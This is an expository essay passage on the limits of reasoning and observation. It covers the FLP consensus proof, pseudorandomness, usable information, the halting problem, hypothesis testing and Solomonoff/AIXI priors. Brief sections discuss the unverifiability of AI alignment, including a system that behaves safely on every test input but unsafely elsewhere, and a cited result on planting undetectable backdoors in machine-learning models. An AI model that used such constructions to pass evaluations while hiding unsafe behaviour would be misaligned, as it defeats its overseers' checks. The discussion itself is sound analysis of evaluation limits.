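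The proof first shows that at least one starting state is bivalent. Any starting state can be turned into any other by changing one computer's number at a time. If every starting state were 0-valent or 1-valent, there would be a 0-valent one and a 1-valent one that differed only in one computer's number. Suppose that computer crashes before doing anything. The other computers can then go through the same events in both cases, so they reach the same decision, although one case should lead to 0 and the other to 1.

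They then show that the system can always put off the decision. Take a bivalent state in which a message is waiting for P. The message may arrive at once or after other events. Suppose its arrival always left the system either 0-valent or 1-valent. Then, for some pair of states one step apart, delivering the message would make the system 0-valent in one and 1-valent in the other. If a computer other than P took the step between them, that step and the delivery could happen in either order with the same result, so a 0-valent state could lead to a 1-valent one, which is impossible. P must therefore take the step.

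P can now determine the outcome alone, by receiving the message either before or after the other step. Lynch calls a computer in this position a decider. Suppose nobody hears from P from this point on. The others must eventually decide without it, because it may have crashed. But P may just be slow, and it may have received the message before or after the other step while its own messages are still on their way. The others have the same local states in both cases, so they reach the same decision, which in one case is a number that is no longer possible. This contradiction means that the message can arrive in some way that leaves the system bivalent.

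Indistinguishability shows that the system can stay bivalent for one more turn, and Fischer and colleagues repeat this step to construct a run that never ends. The computers take turns to receive their oldest waiting messages, and the system is still bivalent after every turn. Every message arrives and no computer crashes, yet none ever decides. The proof has to construct the whole run because this protocol, unlike the generals', need not break a rule at any particular moment.

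The textbook chapter *Valency Arguments* gives a simpler version of the proof, in which the computers work in rounds and at most one misses its turn in each round. It also shows why deadlines help. If every message must arrive by the end of its round, an adversary must crash another computer in each round to keep the system bivalent, and will run out of crashes. A protocol that tolerates $f$ crashes can therefore finish, though it needs more than $f$ rounds. Without deadlines, the adversary only has to delay a computer in each round, and can do so forever.

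More powerful computers wouldn't help, because Fischer and colleagues allow each one to have infinitely many internal states. But if engineers can limit message delays and how slowly a computer may run, the other computers can tell a crashed computer from a slow one, because a long enough silence proves a crash. Lynch, with Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer, designed protocols for networks that may sometimes break such limits. With these protocols, the computers never decide on different numbers, but they may not reach a decision if messages take too long.

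Fischer and colleagues also describe a protocol that works without time limits if more than half the computers are working at the start and none crashes later. They suggest relaxing the requirement that a decision is certain. Ben-Or and Rabin designed protocols that use coin tosses to reach a decision with probability 1.

According to Lynch, the theorem has also influenced people who build real systems. One group of designers discovered that their system couldn't possibly provide a guarantee they thought it provided. They carried on but clarified their claims about what the system did.

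## Which limits would yield to more computing power?

Most people can't immediately name the prime factors of 1591, but they can find them by thinking, because the answer, 37 and 43, is the same in every possible world. After six greens, boxes A and B are both still possible, and button 7 is a different colour in each, so thinking alone can't determine its colour.

In general, thinking can in principle answer a question if the answer is the same in every world compatible with the reasoner's local state, but not if the answer varies among those worlds. This applies to ordinary facts as well as mathematics. A detective whose notes rule out every suspect but one can identify the culprit without further investigation, even if the reasoning takes her a month. If her notes leave two suspects, she can't determine which one is guilty by reasoning for longer.

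The rule counts only worlds that are logically possible. Someone who hasn't factored 1591 may think it could be prime, but there is no world in which it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this "logical uncertainty", where a person is unsure what follows from their own beliefs. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* page gives the example of whether the digit of pi at position $10^{100}$ is odd. It seems reasonable to give this a probability of one half, as with a coin toss, but only one answer is logically possible.

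Moses's definition credits an agent with everything an ideal reasoner could conclude, so by that definition everyone already knows the factors of 1591. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses this problem using an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't quickly factor 1591, although the two answers contain the same fact. The essay suggests that knowing such answers means having a method that produces them in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying, but nobody has found one for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer. This difference is also why a reasoner can sometimes check a stronger party's answer even though it couldn't have found that answer alone.

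### A million bits from a short seed

The lamp with the secret key ran on a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed (the key) into a much longer list of bits. By the definition in lecture slides from MIT, a generator is good enough if no feasible test can tell its lists from coin tosses noticeably more often than guessing would.

Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. As with the lamp, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could try every seed and answer "generator" if one of the outputs matched its list. It would be wrong only if coin tosses happened to match one of the generator's lists, which has a probability of at most

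$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{1{,}000{,}000}} = 2^{-999{,}872}.$$

A machine that tried a billion billion seeds every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

The sorting rule gives different results early and late in the list. Suppose the reasoner knows it is watching the generator and has to predict the next bit. Each bit it sees rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After 50 bits, about $2^{78}$ seeds are left, and about half of them give a 1 next, so even a reasoner with unlimited computing power can only guess. After 300 bits, usually only one seed is left. The other 999,700 bits are then the same in every compatible world, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict them all. A feasible reasoner would still do hardly better than chance on each one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that being unable to predict the next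 bit is equivalent to being unable to tell the list from coin tosses.

Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that good generators leave no shortcut past the search. They build these generators from functions that seem easy to compute and hard to reverse, and someone could discover a shortcut that reverses one of these functions on existing computers. Faster hardware is less of a threat, because each extra bit in the seed doubles the number of possible seeds. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses assumptions of this kind to show that someone who trains a machine-learning model can hide flaws in it from any feasible inspection.

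### What computation can add

Suppose a general intercepts two encrypted letters, each a million bits long. The sender encrypted both by flipping some of the bits, using the generator's output to choose which bits to flip in the "seed letter" and a million coin tosses to choose them in the "coin letter". Only the recipient has a record of the tosses.

The seed letter has at most $2^{128}$ possible originals, and almost certainly only one of them is readable English, so the general could find it with unlimited computing power. No amount of computing power would help him read the coin letter, because it could have come from any text of a million bits, including one that orders an attack and one that orders a retreat. But if the generator is good, no feasible test can tell the two letters apart. A general with ordinary computers therefore can't tell whether he lacks the information to read a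 given letter or only the computing power.

Mutual information doesn't reflect the general's difficulty with the seed letter, because it measures what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on what the reasoner can do. They start with the set $V$ of prediction methods available to it. Each method gives a probability to every possible answer $Y$, either with or without an observation $X$. If a method gives the right answer a probability of $p$, its surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits. Let $H_V(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average surprise that any method in $V$ can achieve with the observation, and $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

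$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose the seed letter is equally likely to order an attack or a retreat. Without the letter, the general's best method gives each order a probability of one half, so his surprise is 1 bit. If he can only use methods that work on plain English, the encrypted letter doesn't reduce his surprise, so it contains no usable information. If someone decrypts it for him, his surprise falls to 0, so the decrypted letter contains 1 bit of usable information. The mutual information between the letter and the order is 1 bit both before and after decryption. Xu and colleagues prove that their measure equals mutual information if $V$ contains every possible method.

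According to *Data Checklist* (2024), processing makes existing information more usable but doesn't create any. This is a better account of the increase in usable information than calling it a violation of the data processing inequality, as some have. The inequality is about mutual information, which doesn't increase when someone decrypts the letter. Usable information can increase only if the processing is beyond the reasoner's own methods. If the general could already decrypt a letter and then apply any of his reading methods, he would do just as well with the encrypted letter, so someone else's decryption wouldn't give him any more usable information.

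Xu and colleagues also prove that the usable information is zero for every $V$ when the observation is independent of the answer. The coin letter is independent of the order it contains, and the six greens are independent of whether the box is A or B, so no computation can make either useful.

Finzi and colleagues define a related measure called epiplexity. Among all the prediction programs that run within a time limit, they choose the one with the smallest sum of length and average surprise. The length of that program is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer can learn from the data within the limit. The program's average surprise measures how random the data look to that observer. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator looks almost completely random to a feasible observer and has almost no structure that such an observer can learn.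 An observer with unlimited computing power would find no more randomness in the output than in the seed.

Other computations produce structure that a limited observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so an unlimited reasoner could have worked out from the rules everything that AlphaZero learned from self-play. But AlphaZero couldn't search every possible game to find the best moves, and what it learned from self-play made it a far better player.

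In one of their experiments, both missing information and computing power limited a language model's predictions. They took rows of 32 random bits and applied four times a fixed rule that set each bit according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They then removed the first $h$ bits of the original row and trained the model to predict the final row from the rest. The computing power needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if the model were trying all $2^h$ ways of filling the gap. Even at that score, $h$ bits of uncertainty about the final row remained, because nothing in the model's input determined the missing bits.

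### Questions that no program can always answer

Some questions have the same answer in every compatible world, yet no program can answer them in every case, however fast it runs. One example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The program and the input fix the answer. If the program stops, someone who runs it for long enough will see it stop, but if it is still running after a trillion steps, it might stop at the next one or never.

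No program can always determine correctly whether a given program will stop on a given input. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. D runs for ever if H's output is "yes" and stops if it is "no". So when D runs on its own text, it runs for ever if H's output is that D will stop, and stops if H's output is that it won't. H is wrong in both cases, and a faster version of H would be wrong for the same reason.

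In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program doubles every number. To find out whether a program M stops on an input $w$, a programmer could write a new program that takes a number, runs M on $w$, ignores the result and then returns double the number. The new program doubles every number if M stops on $w$, and never returns anything if M doesn't. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

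Both theorems apply only to methods that a computer could carry out. Logicians also consider hypothetical oracles, which give the right answer to every question of some type without computing it. An oracle for the halting problem could determine whether any ordinary program stops. But no oracle for questions about programs could determine from six greens what colour button 7 gives, because that colour varies among the worlds compatible with the six greens.

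The theorems also assume that programs can use unlimited memory. A program with $n$ bits of memory and no further input can be in at most $2^n$ different states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself for ever. An observer could therefore always find out whether it stops, but with only 300 bits of memory this could take about $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps. On real computers, more computing power could in principle overcome the halting problem, but no realistic increase would be enough in the worst case.

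### Verifying an AI system

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to AI systems. His preprint assumes that a generally intelligent system can carry out any computation, with no limit on memory, and that safety is a property of what the system computes over all possible inputs. On these assumptions, the theorem implies that no single verifier can give the right answer about the safety of every such system. The theorem does not rule out verifying one particular system, which may be all a developer needs, or choosing a design that is easy to verify.

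Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search could verify any one fixed, finite system, though it could take far too long. He also points out that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems. A developer with one system might not need such a general guarantee, but he argues that a system able to rewrite itself could become any finite system.

He also concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. This is true for some ways of rewriting a program, but it doesn't follow from his theorem, which applies to algorithms that must also deal with programs whose present safety is unknown. In one of his examples, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewritten version never answers any input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe when it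 rewrites itself, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists three results by Agarwal that correspond to the different kinds of limit. For networks that pass data in one direction only, checking a property over all inputs is at least as hard as a large class of search problems with no known fast method. For systems that can carry out any computation, no algorithm can check a property in every case. A finite number of observations can't generally certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann stresses that these results concern the worst case, so particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

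Gumbau Mezquita also gives a version of the result about finite observations. For any finite set of test inputs, he constructs a system that behaves safely on all of them and unsafely on every other input. The result doesn't require a system that can carry out any computation, although he treats it as another consequence of that ability. Box B, with its ten buttons and one lamp, has the same effect on a reasoner who presses only buttons 1 to 6. An oracle wouldn't help a verifier who sees only the test results, since a safe system could have produced the same ones. If the verifier could also read the programs, it would have different evidence about the two systems, and the remaining difficulty would be working out what each program does.

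## What changes when the observations are only nearly the same?

Two real situations rarely give a reasoner exactly the same evidence. If one coin is fair and another comes up heads 51 per cent of the time, each toss gives a little information about which coin it is. How well a reasoner can tell the two situations apart depends on the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event.

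A single toss has two outcomes, so there are four events to compare. "Heads" has probability 0.50 with the fair coin and 0.51 with the biased one. "Tails" has probability 0.50 and 0.49. "Heads or tails" is certain with both coins, and "neither" is impossible with both. The distance is the largest difference, 0.01. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives several equivalent ways to calculate it. One is to add up the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and subtract the total from 1, which here gives $1 - (0.50 + 0.49) = 0.01$.

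### A floor under the two errors

Suppose a reasoner sees a record of tosses, which may contain one toss or a million, and must say "fair" or "biased". Let $P_0$ be the probabilities of the possible records with the fair coin and $P_1$ their probabilities with the biased coin. Let $R$ be the set of records after which the reasoner says "biased". It is wrong about the fair coin with probability $P_0(R)$ and wrong about the biased coin with probability $1 - P_1(R)$. The two errors add up to

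$$P_0(R) + 1 - P_1(R) = 1 - \big[P_1(R) - P_0(R)\big] \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The last step holds because $R$ is an event, and no event has a larger difference in probability than the distance. A reasoner that makes random choices is in effect picking $R$ at random. The bound holds for every $R$ it might pick, so it also holds on average.

If the distance is 0, as in the exact tie between boxes A and B, the two error probabilities add up to at least 1. If the distance is 1, the bound is 0 and the reasoner may be able to avoid both errors. After one toss of the coin, the error probabilities add up to at least 0.99, so at least one of them is 49.5 per cent or more.

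Statisticians call this argument Le Cam's two-point method, after Lucien Le Cam, and also use it to prove limits on how accurate estimates can be. Suppose someone claims that their method can estimate any coin's chance of heads from 100 tosses to within half a percentage point, 95 times in 100. We could then tell the two coins apart by choosing whichever of 50 and 51 per cent is closer to the estimate, and the two error probabilities would add up to at most 0.10. But the distance between the coins after 100 tosses is only about 0.08, so the error probabilities must add up to at least about 0.92, and the claim is false. *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (2026) includes a proof that also uses an estimate to choose the nearer of two candidates.

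### The best that skill can do

A reasoner can reach this bound with the likelihood ratio test, which names the coin that makes the observed record more probable. Each possible record $x$ adds $P_0(x)$ to the sum of the two error probabilities if the reasoner says "biased" after seeing it, and $P_1(x)$ if the reasoner says "fair". The test always adds the smaller of the two, so it minimizes the sum, which is then $\sum_x \min(P_0(x), P_1(x)) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$.

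For $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} = \left(\frac{0.51}{0.50}\right)^{h} \left(\frac{0.49}{0.50}\right)^{n-h}.$$

It is greater than 1 when heads make up more than about 50.5 per cent of the tosses. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the best possible test is to count the heads and see whether their share is above that threshold. The table gives this test's approximate results.

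| Tosses | Distance between the coins | Sum of the two errors | Chance of error with each coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 27,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.08% |

In 27,000 tosses, the fair coin gives 13,500 heads on average and the biased coin gives 13,770. The dividing line is 13,635, 135 away from each average. Chance typically moves the count about 82 away from its average, and moves it past the line about one time in 20. More tosses help because the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the typical effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number.

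If both coins are fair, both averages are 13,500. Every record has the same probability with either coin, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the two error probabilities add up to 1, however many tosses the reasoner observes.

Skill matters in telling the fair coin from the biased one because a reasoner can easily do worse than the likelihood ratio test. Someone who says "biased" whenever more than half of the 27,000 tosses are heads will almost never be wrong about the biased coin, but will be wrong about the fair coin nearly half the time. The two error rates add up to about 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the likelihood ratio test. Someone who forgets three quarters of the tosses and makes the best use of the rest will be wrong about 21 per cent of the time with each coin, and would need 108,000 tosses to do as well as the test does with 27,000.

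A careful person with a pencil can count heads, and no intelligence can do better with the same tosses. But in other problems, such as the lamp with the secret key, a reasoner with limited computing power may fall far short of the best possible test.

The likelihood ratio test is also the best choice when one error matters more than the other. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a test for a lethal illness, where a missed case is far worse than a false alarm. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if a tester sets a limit on one error, comparing the likelihood ratio with a threshold, which need not be 1, makes the other error as small as possible. Suppose the tester may call a fair coin biased only one time in 100. With 27,000 tosses, the dividing line moves up to about 13,691 heads. The tester then misses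 the biased coin about 17 per cent of the time, and no other test that meets the limit misses it less often.

A reasoner can save tosses by choosing when to stop. Abraham Wald designed a test in which the reasoner recalculates the likelihood ratio after every toss and stops once it favours one coin strongly enough. If the reasoner stops at odds of 19 to 1, the chance of each error is about 5 per cent, as before, but the test takes only about 13,000 tosses on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer tosses on average. With two fair coins, the ratio stays at 1, so the reasoner never stops.

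### What a small difference costs

If two worlds give the observations even slightly different probabilities, a reasoner that can keep making independent observations can make both errors as small as it likes. Pensia and colleagues note that the error of the best test eventually falls exponentially with the number of observations. For the two coins, once the error is small, every 46,000 or so further tosses divide it by about ten, so the reasoner can estimate how many tosses it needs to become more certain. If both coins were fair, no number of tosses would help it tell them apart.

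The distance for a single observation doesn't determine how many observations are needed to tell two sources apart. Suppose one box never shows red and another shows red on one press in 100, at random. The distance between them for one press is 0.01, the same as for one toss of the two coins. But a single red identifies the second box, and 230 presses are enough to bring the sum of the two errors below 0.10. The coins need 27,000 tosses because a head is only slightly more likely with the biased coin and is never conclusive.

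A different measure accounts for this. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use the Hellinger divergence, which is the sum over all outcomes of the squared difference between the square roots of their probabilities:

$$d^2_{\mathrm{hel}}(p, q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2.$$

The number of observations needed to bring the sum of errors below 0.10 is $1/d^2_{\mathrm{hel}}$, up to a constant factor. This expression is about 100 for the boxes and 10,000 for the coins, and the number actually needed is between two and three times as large in both cases.

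There is also a limit on how fast any two worlds can come apart. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves it on the way to a bound on testing AI models for rare failures. For the coins, the idea is to generate both records from the same random numbers. Draw a number from 1 to 100 for each toss. Let the fair coin show heads for 1 to 50 and the biased coin show heads for 1 to 51. Each coin then has the right chance of heads, and the two differ only when the number is 51. After $m$ draws, the two records are identical with probability $0.99^m$, and a reasoner that sees identical records has the same chance of saying "biased" in both cases. In general, the errors after $m$ independent observations add up to at least

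$$(1 - \mathrm{TV})^m,$$

where TV is the distance for one observation. After ten tosses, for example, they add up to at least 0.90. The true figure for the coins is higher, at about 0.97, but the boxes meet the bound exactly. No two worlds at a distance of 0.01 separate faster than they do.

### When the observations run out

Coins take many more tosses to tell apart when their chances of heads are closer. A reasoner needs about $2.7/d^2$ tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one whose chance of heads is $\tfrac{1}{2} + d$, with each kind of error held to 5 per cent. At one toss a second, a coin with a 51 per cent chance of heads takes about 27,000 tosses, or seven and a half hours. A 50.1 per cent coin takes 2.7 million tosses, or a month, and a 50.01 per cent coin takes 270 million, or eight and a half years.

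After only 100 tosses, a reasoner can barely distinguish the 50.01 per cent coin from a fair one. The probabilities of the two possible errors add up to at least 0.999, and thinking harder about the same tosses can't lower that total. Observations are often limited in this way, because a patient can give only so much blood and some events happen only once. But more tosses could in principle separate these coins, so it makes sense to ask for them. If both coins were fair, more tosses wouldn't help, and the reasoner would have to ask for a different kind of evidence.

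For any given biased coin, some number of tosses is enough to tell it reliably from a fair one, but no number is enough for every biased coin. *High-Dimensional Statistics* illustrates this with bell curves. Given $n$ observations, nobody can reliably tell a bell curve centred on 0 from one of the same width centred on $1/n$. Making $n$ larger doesn't help, because the second curve then moves closer to the first. Similarly, after 27,000 tosses a reasoner can be fairly confident that a coin is fair rather than 51 per cent heads, but it has almost no evidence against 50.01 per cent. Tosses alone can therefore never establish that a coin is exactly fair.

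These calculations assume that the reasoner knows exactly how each world produces its observations. If the reasoner is even slightly unsure, two worlds that were hard to tell apart can become impossible to tell apart. Suppose a clerk records the tosses but loses one in 100, and the reasoner doesn't know whether the clerk tends to lose heads or tails. In 100 tosses, the fair coin gives 50 heads and 50 tails on average. If the clerk loses only tails, 50 heads and 49 tails remain. The biased coin gives 51 heads and 49 tails on average, so if the clerk loses only heads, the record has the same 50 heads and 49 tails. If the losses are otherwise random, the two records have exactly the same probabilities, so no number of tosses would distinguish these two cases.

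Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the fraction of lost observations is at least as large as the total variation distance for one observation. They also give an example in which a tester slightly underestimates such interference. As the observations accumulate, the sum of the test's two error probabilities approaches 1, which is no better than guessing. The clerk's employer could avoid the problem by checking some of the records against a film of the tosses, which would show whether heads or tails were going missing.

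## Can a prior belief settle what observation cannot?

When observations leave a question open, a prior can make a reasoner right most of the time, but not every time. Suppose a factory makes 99 boxes of type A for every box of type B, and a reasoner who has seen six greens has to name the type of the box in front of it. If it always answers "A", it will be right about 99 per cent of the time but wrong about every box of type B.

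| Policy | Right about an A box | Right about a B box | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "A" | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Answer "B" at random once in 100 times | 99% | 1% | 98.02% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer "B" | 0% | 100% | 1% |

The first two percentages still add up to 100 in every row. The factory's proportions affect only the average. A shop that sells thousands of boxes may care only about that average, but a customer with a B box gets no benefit from the reasoner's excellent record.

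The average also depends on the reasoner being right about the proportions. If the factory changes its methods and only 30 per cent of new boxes are of type A, a reasoner that always answers "A" will be right 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, and it cannot detect the change from the six greens.

### Choosing without knowing

People often have to act before they know which world they are in, and being 99 per cent sure of the answer isn't always enough. Suppose a shop makes £10 when it sells an A box and loses £2,000 when it sells a B box, because a red lamp shuts down the customer's machinery. The average result of selling a box is

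$$0.99 \times £10 - 0.01 \times £2{,}000 = -£10.10.$$

The shop should keep the box, although it is almost certainly harmless. Selling pays only if fewer than about one box in 201 is of type B. The owner therefore doesn't need an exact prior, and two owners who disagree about the proportion can still agree on what to do if their estimates are both above or both below that threshold.

The shop may also have an option that is safe with either type of box. It could disconnect buttons 7 to 10 and sell the box as a six-button model for a profit of £6. The owner can choose this without any prior. Similarly, if one drug treats both of the diseases that the doctor's blood test can't separate, she can prescribe it without knowing which one the patient has.

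Disconnecting the buttons for safety can reduce the owner's income. If only one box in 1,000 were of type B, selling the boxes unchanged would bring in £7.99 on average, compared with £6 with the buttons disconnected. An owner who trusts that figure would take the risk unless they couldn't afford a single £2,000 loss.

### A preference for short programs

The shop's owner could get the proportions from the factory, but for many questions, such as which law of nature is true, nobody has a count of past cases. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to work for any sequence of observations. It favours sequences that a short computer program can produce.

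To construct it, choose a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and imagine feeding it random bits. A particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The prior probability of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|},$$

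where $U$ is the machine, $|p|$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to one already counted.

Suppose the shortest program for box A, "every button gives green", takes 20 bits. The shortest program for box B takes 24, because it must also specify the exception. Counting only these two programs, the prior odds are $2^4$, or 16 to 1, in favour of A. The odds are still 16 to 1 after six greens, because the Bayes factor is 1. The same prior would favour box A over box C, because describing C's odd part takes extra bits, but no button press could confirm or correct that ranking.

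There is a good mathematical case for such a prior. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a reasoner can treat every candidate rule as a forecaster and average their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have done well. If a forecaster starts with weight $w$, the reasoner's total surprise never exceeds that forecaster's by more than $-\log_2 w$ bits, whatever the sequence is. For a starting weight of $2^{-24}$, the excess is at most 24 bits, even after a million observations. A reasoner that gives some weight to every computable rule therefore eventually predicts almost as well as the best of them. Marcus Hutter claims in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that this prior solves the old problem of how to choose prior probabilities.

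However, the 24 bits limit only the reasoner's surprise at what it observes. A reasoner that presses only buttons 1 to 6 may predict every colour correctly forever and still have no evidence about button 7.

The prior also depends on the choice of machine. Another universal machine might have a built-in command for "green except the seventh", so that B takes 5 bits while A still takes 20. The odds are then 32,768 to 1 in favour of B. Defenders of the approach cite the invariance theorem, which states that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This constant hardly matters when the data run to billions of bits, but the earlier ranking of A and B depended on a difference of only 4 bits. Sterkenburg points out that the choice of machine can change the probability of any given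 sequence by any factor.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) accept that when a sequence is short, someone can choose a machine that predicts whichever continuation they like. They suggest reducing this problem by placing everything the reasoner has already learned before the new data. That seems sensible, but most of the help then comes from earlier observations rather than from the preference for short programs.

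No real reasoner can use the prior exactly either, because no program can compute it. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam found an argument that rules out any computable substitute with the same guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, it is possible to build a box that runs the same predictor. At each press, the box computes the predictor's probability for each colour and shows a colour whose probability is no more than one half. The predictor therefore never learns to predict the box, even though the box follows a fixed, computable rule.

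Approximations to Solomonoff's prior are computable, so they lose the guarantee. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this leaves the prior's defenders without a good answer to the problem of choosing a machine. They can reply that different versions of the exact prior converge as data come in, but nobody can use the exact prior, and the usable approximations don't always converge.

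Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantee depends on a preference for simplicity. It holds because the reasoner gives some weight to every rule on the list, and a prior that favoured long programs over short ones could do the same. The theorem therefore supports keeping an open mind about computable rules, but gives much less support to the idea that the simpler of two tied rivals is more likely to be true.

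### An agent that never explores

Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior from predicting to acting. His theoretical agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment, weights them by a universal prior, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It has unlimited computing power, so by this definition it is about as intelligent as a reasoner can be. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can still behave very badly if it starts with the wrong prior.

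Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". It is built around a routine, which can be any that a computer could follow, such as pressing button 1 for ever. A "hell" environment behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The prior favours hell over the ordinary mixture of environments by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. Every environment still has some weight, so this counts as a universal prior.

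Suppose future reward is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the odds on hell are 100 to 1. While the agent follows the routine, hell and the ordinary mixture assign the same probabilities to everything it sees, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. By its own beliefs, if it departs from the routine it will get no reward with probability 100/101 and at most 1 with probability 1/101, so departing is worth less than 0.01. If button 1 brings a reward of 0.02 each time and button 2 would in fact bring 1, AIXI will keep pressing button 1 as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

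The ordinary environment and hell are equivalent under the routine policy, but not under every policy. Pressing button 2 once would show which one is real. AIXI works this out but still doesn't press it, because its prior makes disaster almost certain if it does. AIXI already has unlimited computing power, so more wouldn't change its choice.

Leike and Hutter apply the result to a task in which the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the routine gets only every third bit right, AIXI can get stuck at one third, even though random guessing would get half. The trap doesn't work if the agent cares only about its next reward, because a threat about the distant future then doesn't affect its choices. Leike and Hutter also describe a prior that makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016)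 adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter agree that these priors come from unnatural machines, but they know of no satisfactory test for whether a machine is natural. A designer could require that a short program let the chosen machine imitate some standard machine, but for the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that program needs at most 7 bits. The designer would also have to choose the standard machine, which raises the original problem of how to choose a machine.

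A better remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by following its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, which eventually does well on average under any universal prior. To do so, it must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and a single one can lose it everything if hell is real.

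### Where a good prior comes from

The reasoner in the factory did well because its prior matched the factory's output. Suppose it got the figure of 99 per cent from a foreman who had opened thousands of boxes. The prior then carries information from his observations, because he would have given a different figure if the factory had made mostly B boxes.

However, this information is about the factory, not the box on the table. The foreman would have given the same figure whichever type the box was.

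Evolution can supply a prior in a similar way. If an animal is born wary of snakes because less wary animals died young in earlier generations, its wariness carries information about the world those generations lived in. Evolution would probably have produced a different animal in a world without dangerous snakes. The animal's starting state would then differ between the two worlds, so the first premise of the indistinguishability argument fails, even if the animal has never seen a snake.

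Earlier experience can also keep a reasoner from accepting a conclusion that new data seem to support. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a man who has seen houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and knows that the next is number 5. He takes the idea that the street follows the prime numbers more seriously than his friend does, who hasn't seen number 5. But because he has walked down many streets, he may still think it more likely that number 4 is missing.

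A prior can also match the world by luck. Suppose one reasoner starts 99 per cent sure of A and another 99 per cent sure of B, neither for any reason. One of them will be nearly certain of the truth, but neither can tell from the six greens which one. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief that is right by luck, or one that comes from a reliable process such as evolution, counts as knowledge. Whether or not it does, the lucky reasoner has no guarantee about the next box.

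The no-free-lunch theorem is a related result about learning methods. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) loosely summarizes it as saying that if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than another. Suppose each of buttons 7 to 10 could be green or red, which makes 16 possible boxes, all equally likely. Any prediction for the four buttons will get two of them right on average. "All green" is completely right for one box in 16, and so is "green, red, red, green", even though "all green" feels more sensible. To do better, a method needs an assumption that makes some boxes more likely than others, and the assumption helps only if it fits the boxes that turn up.

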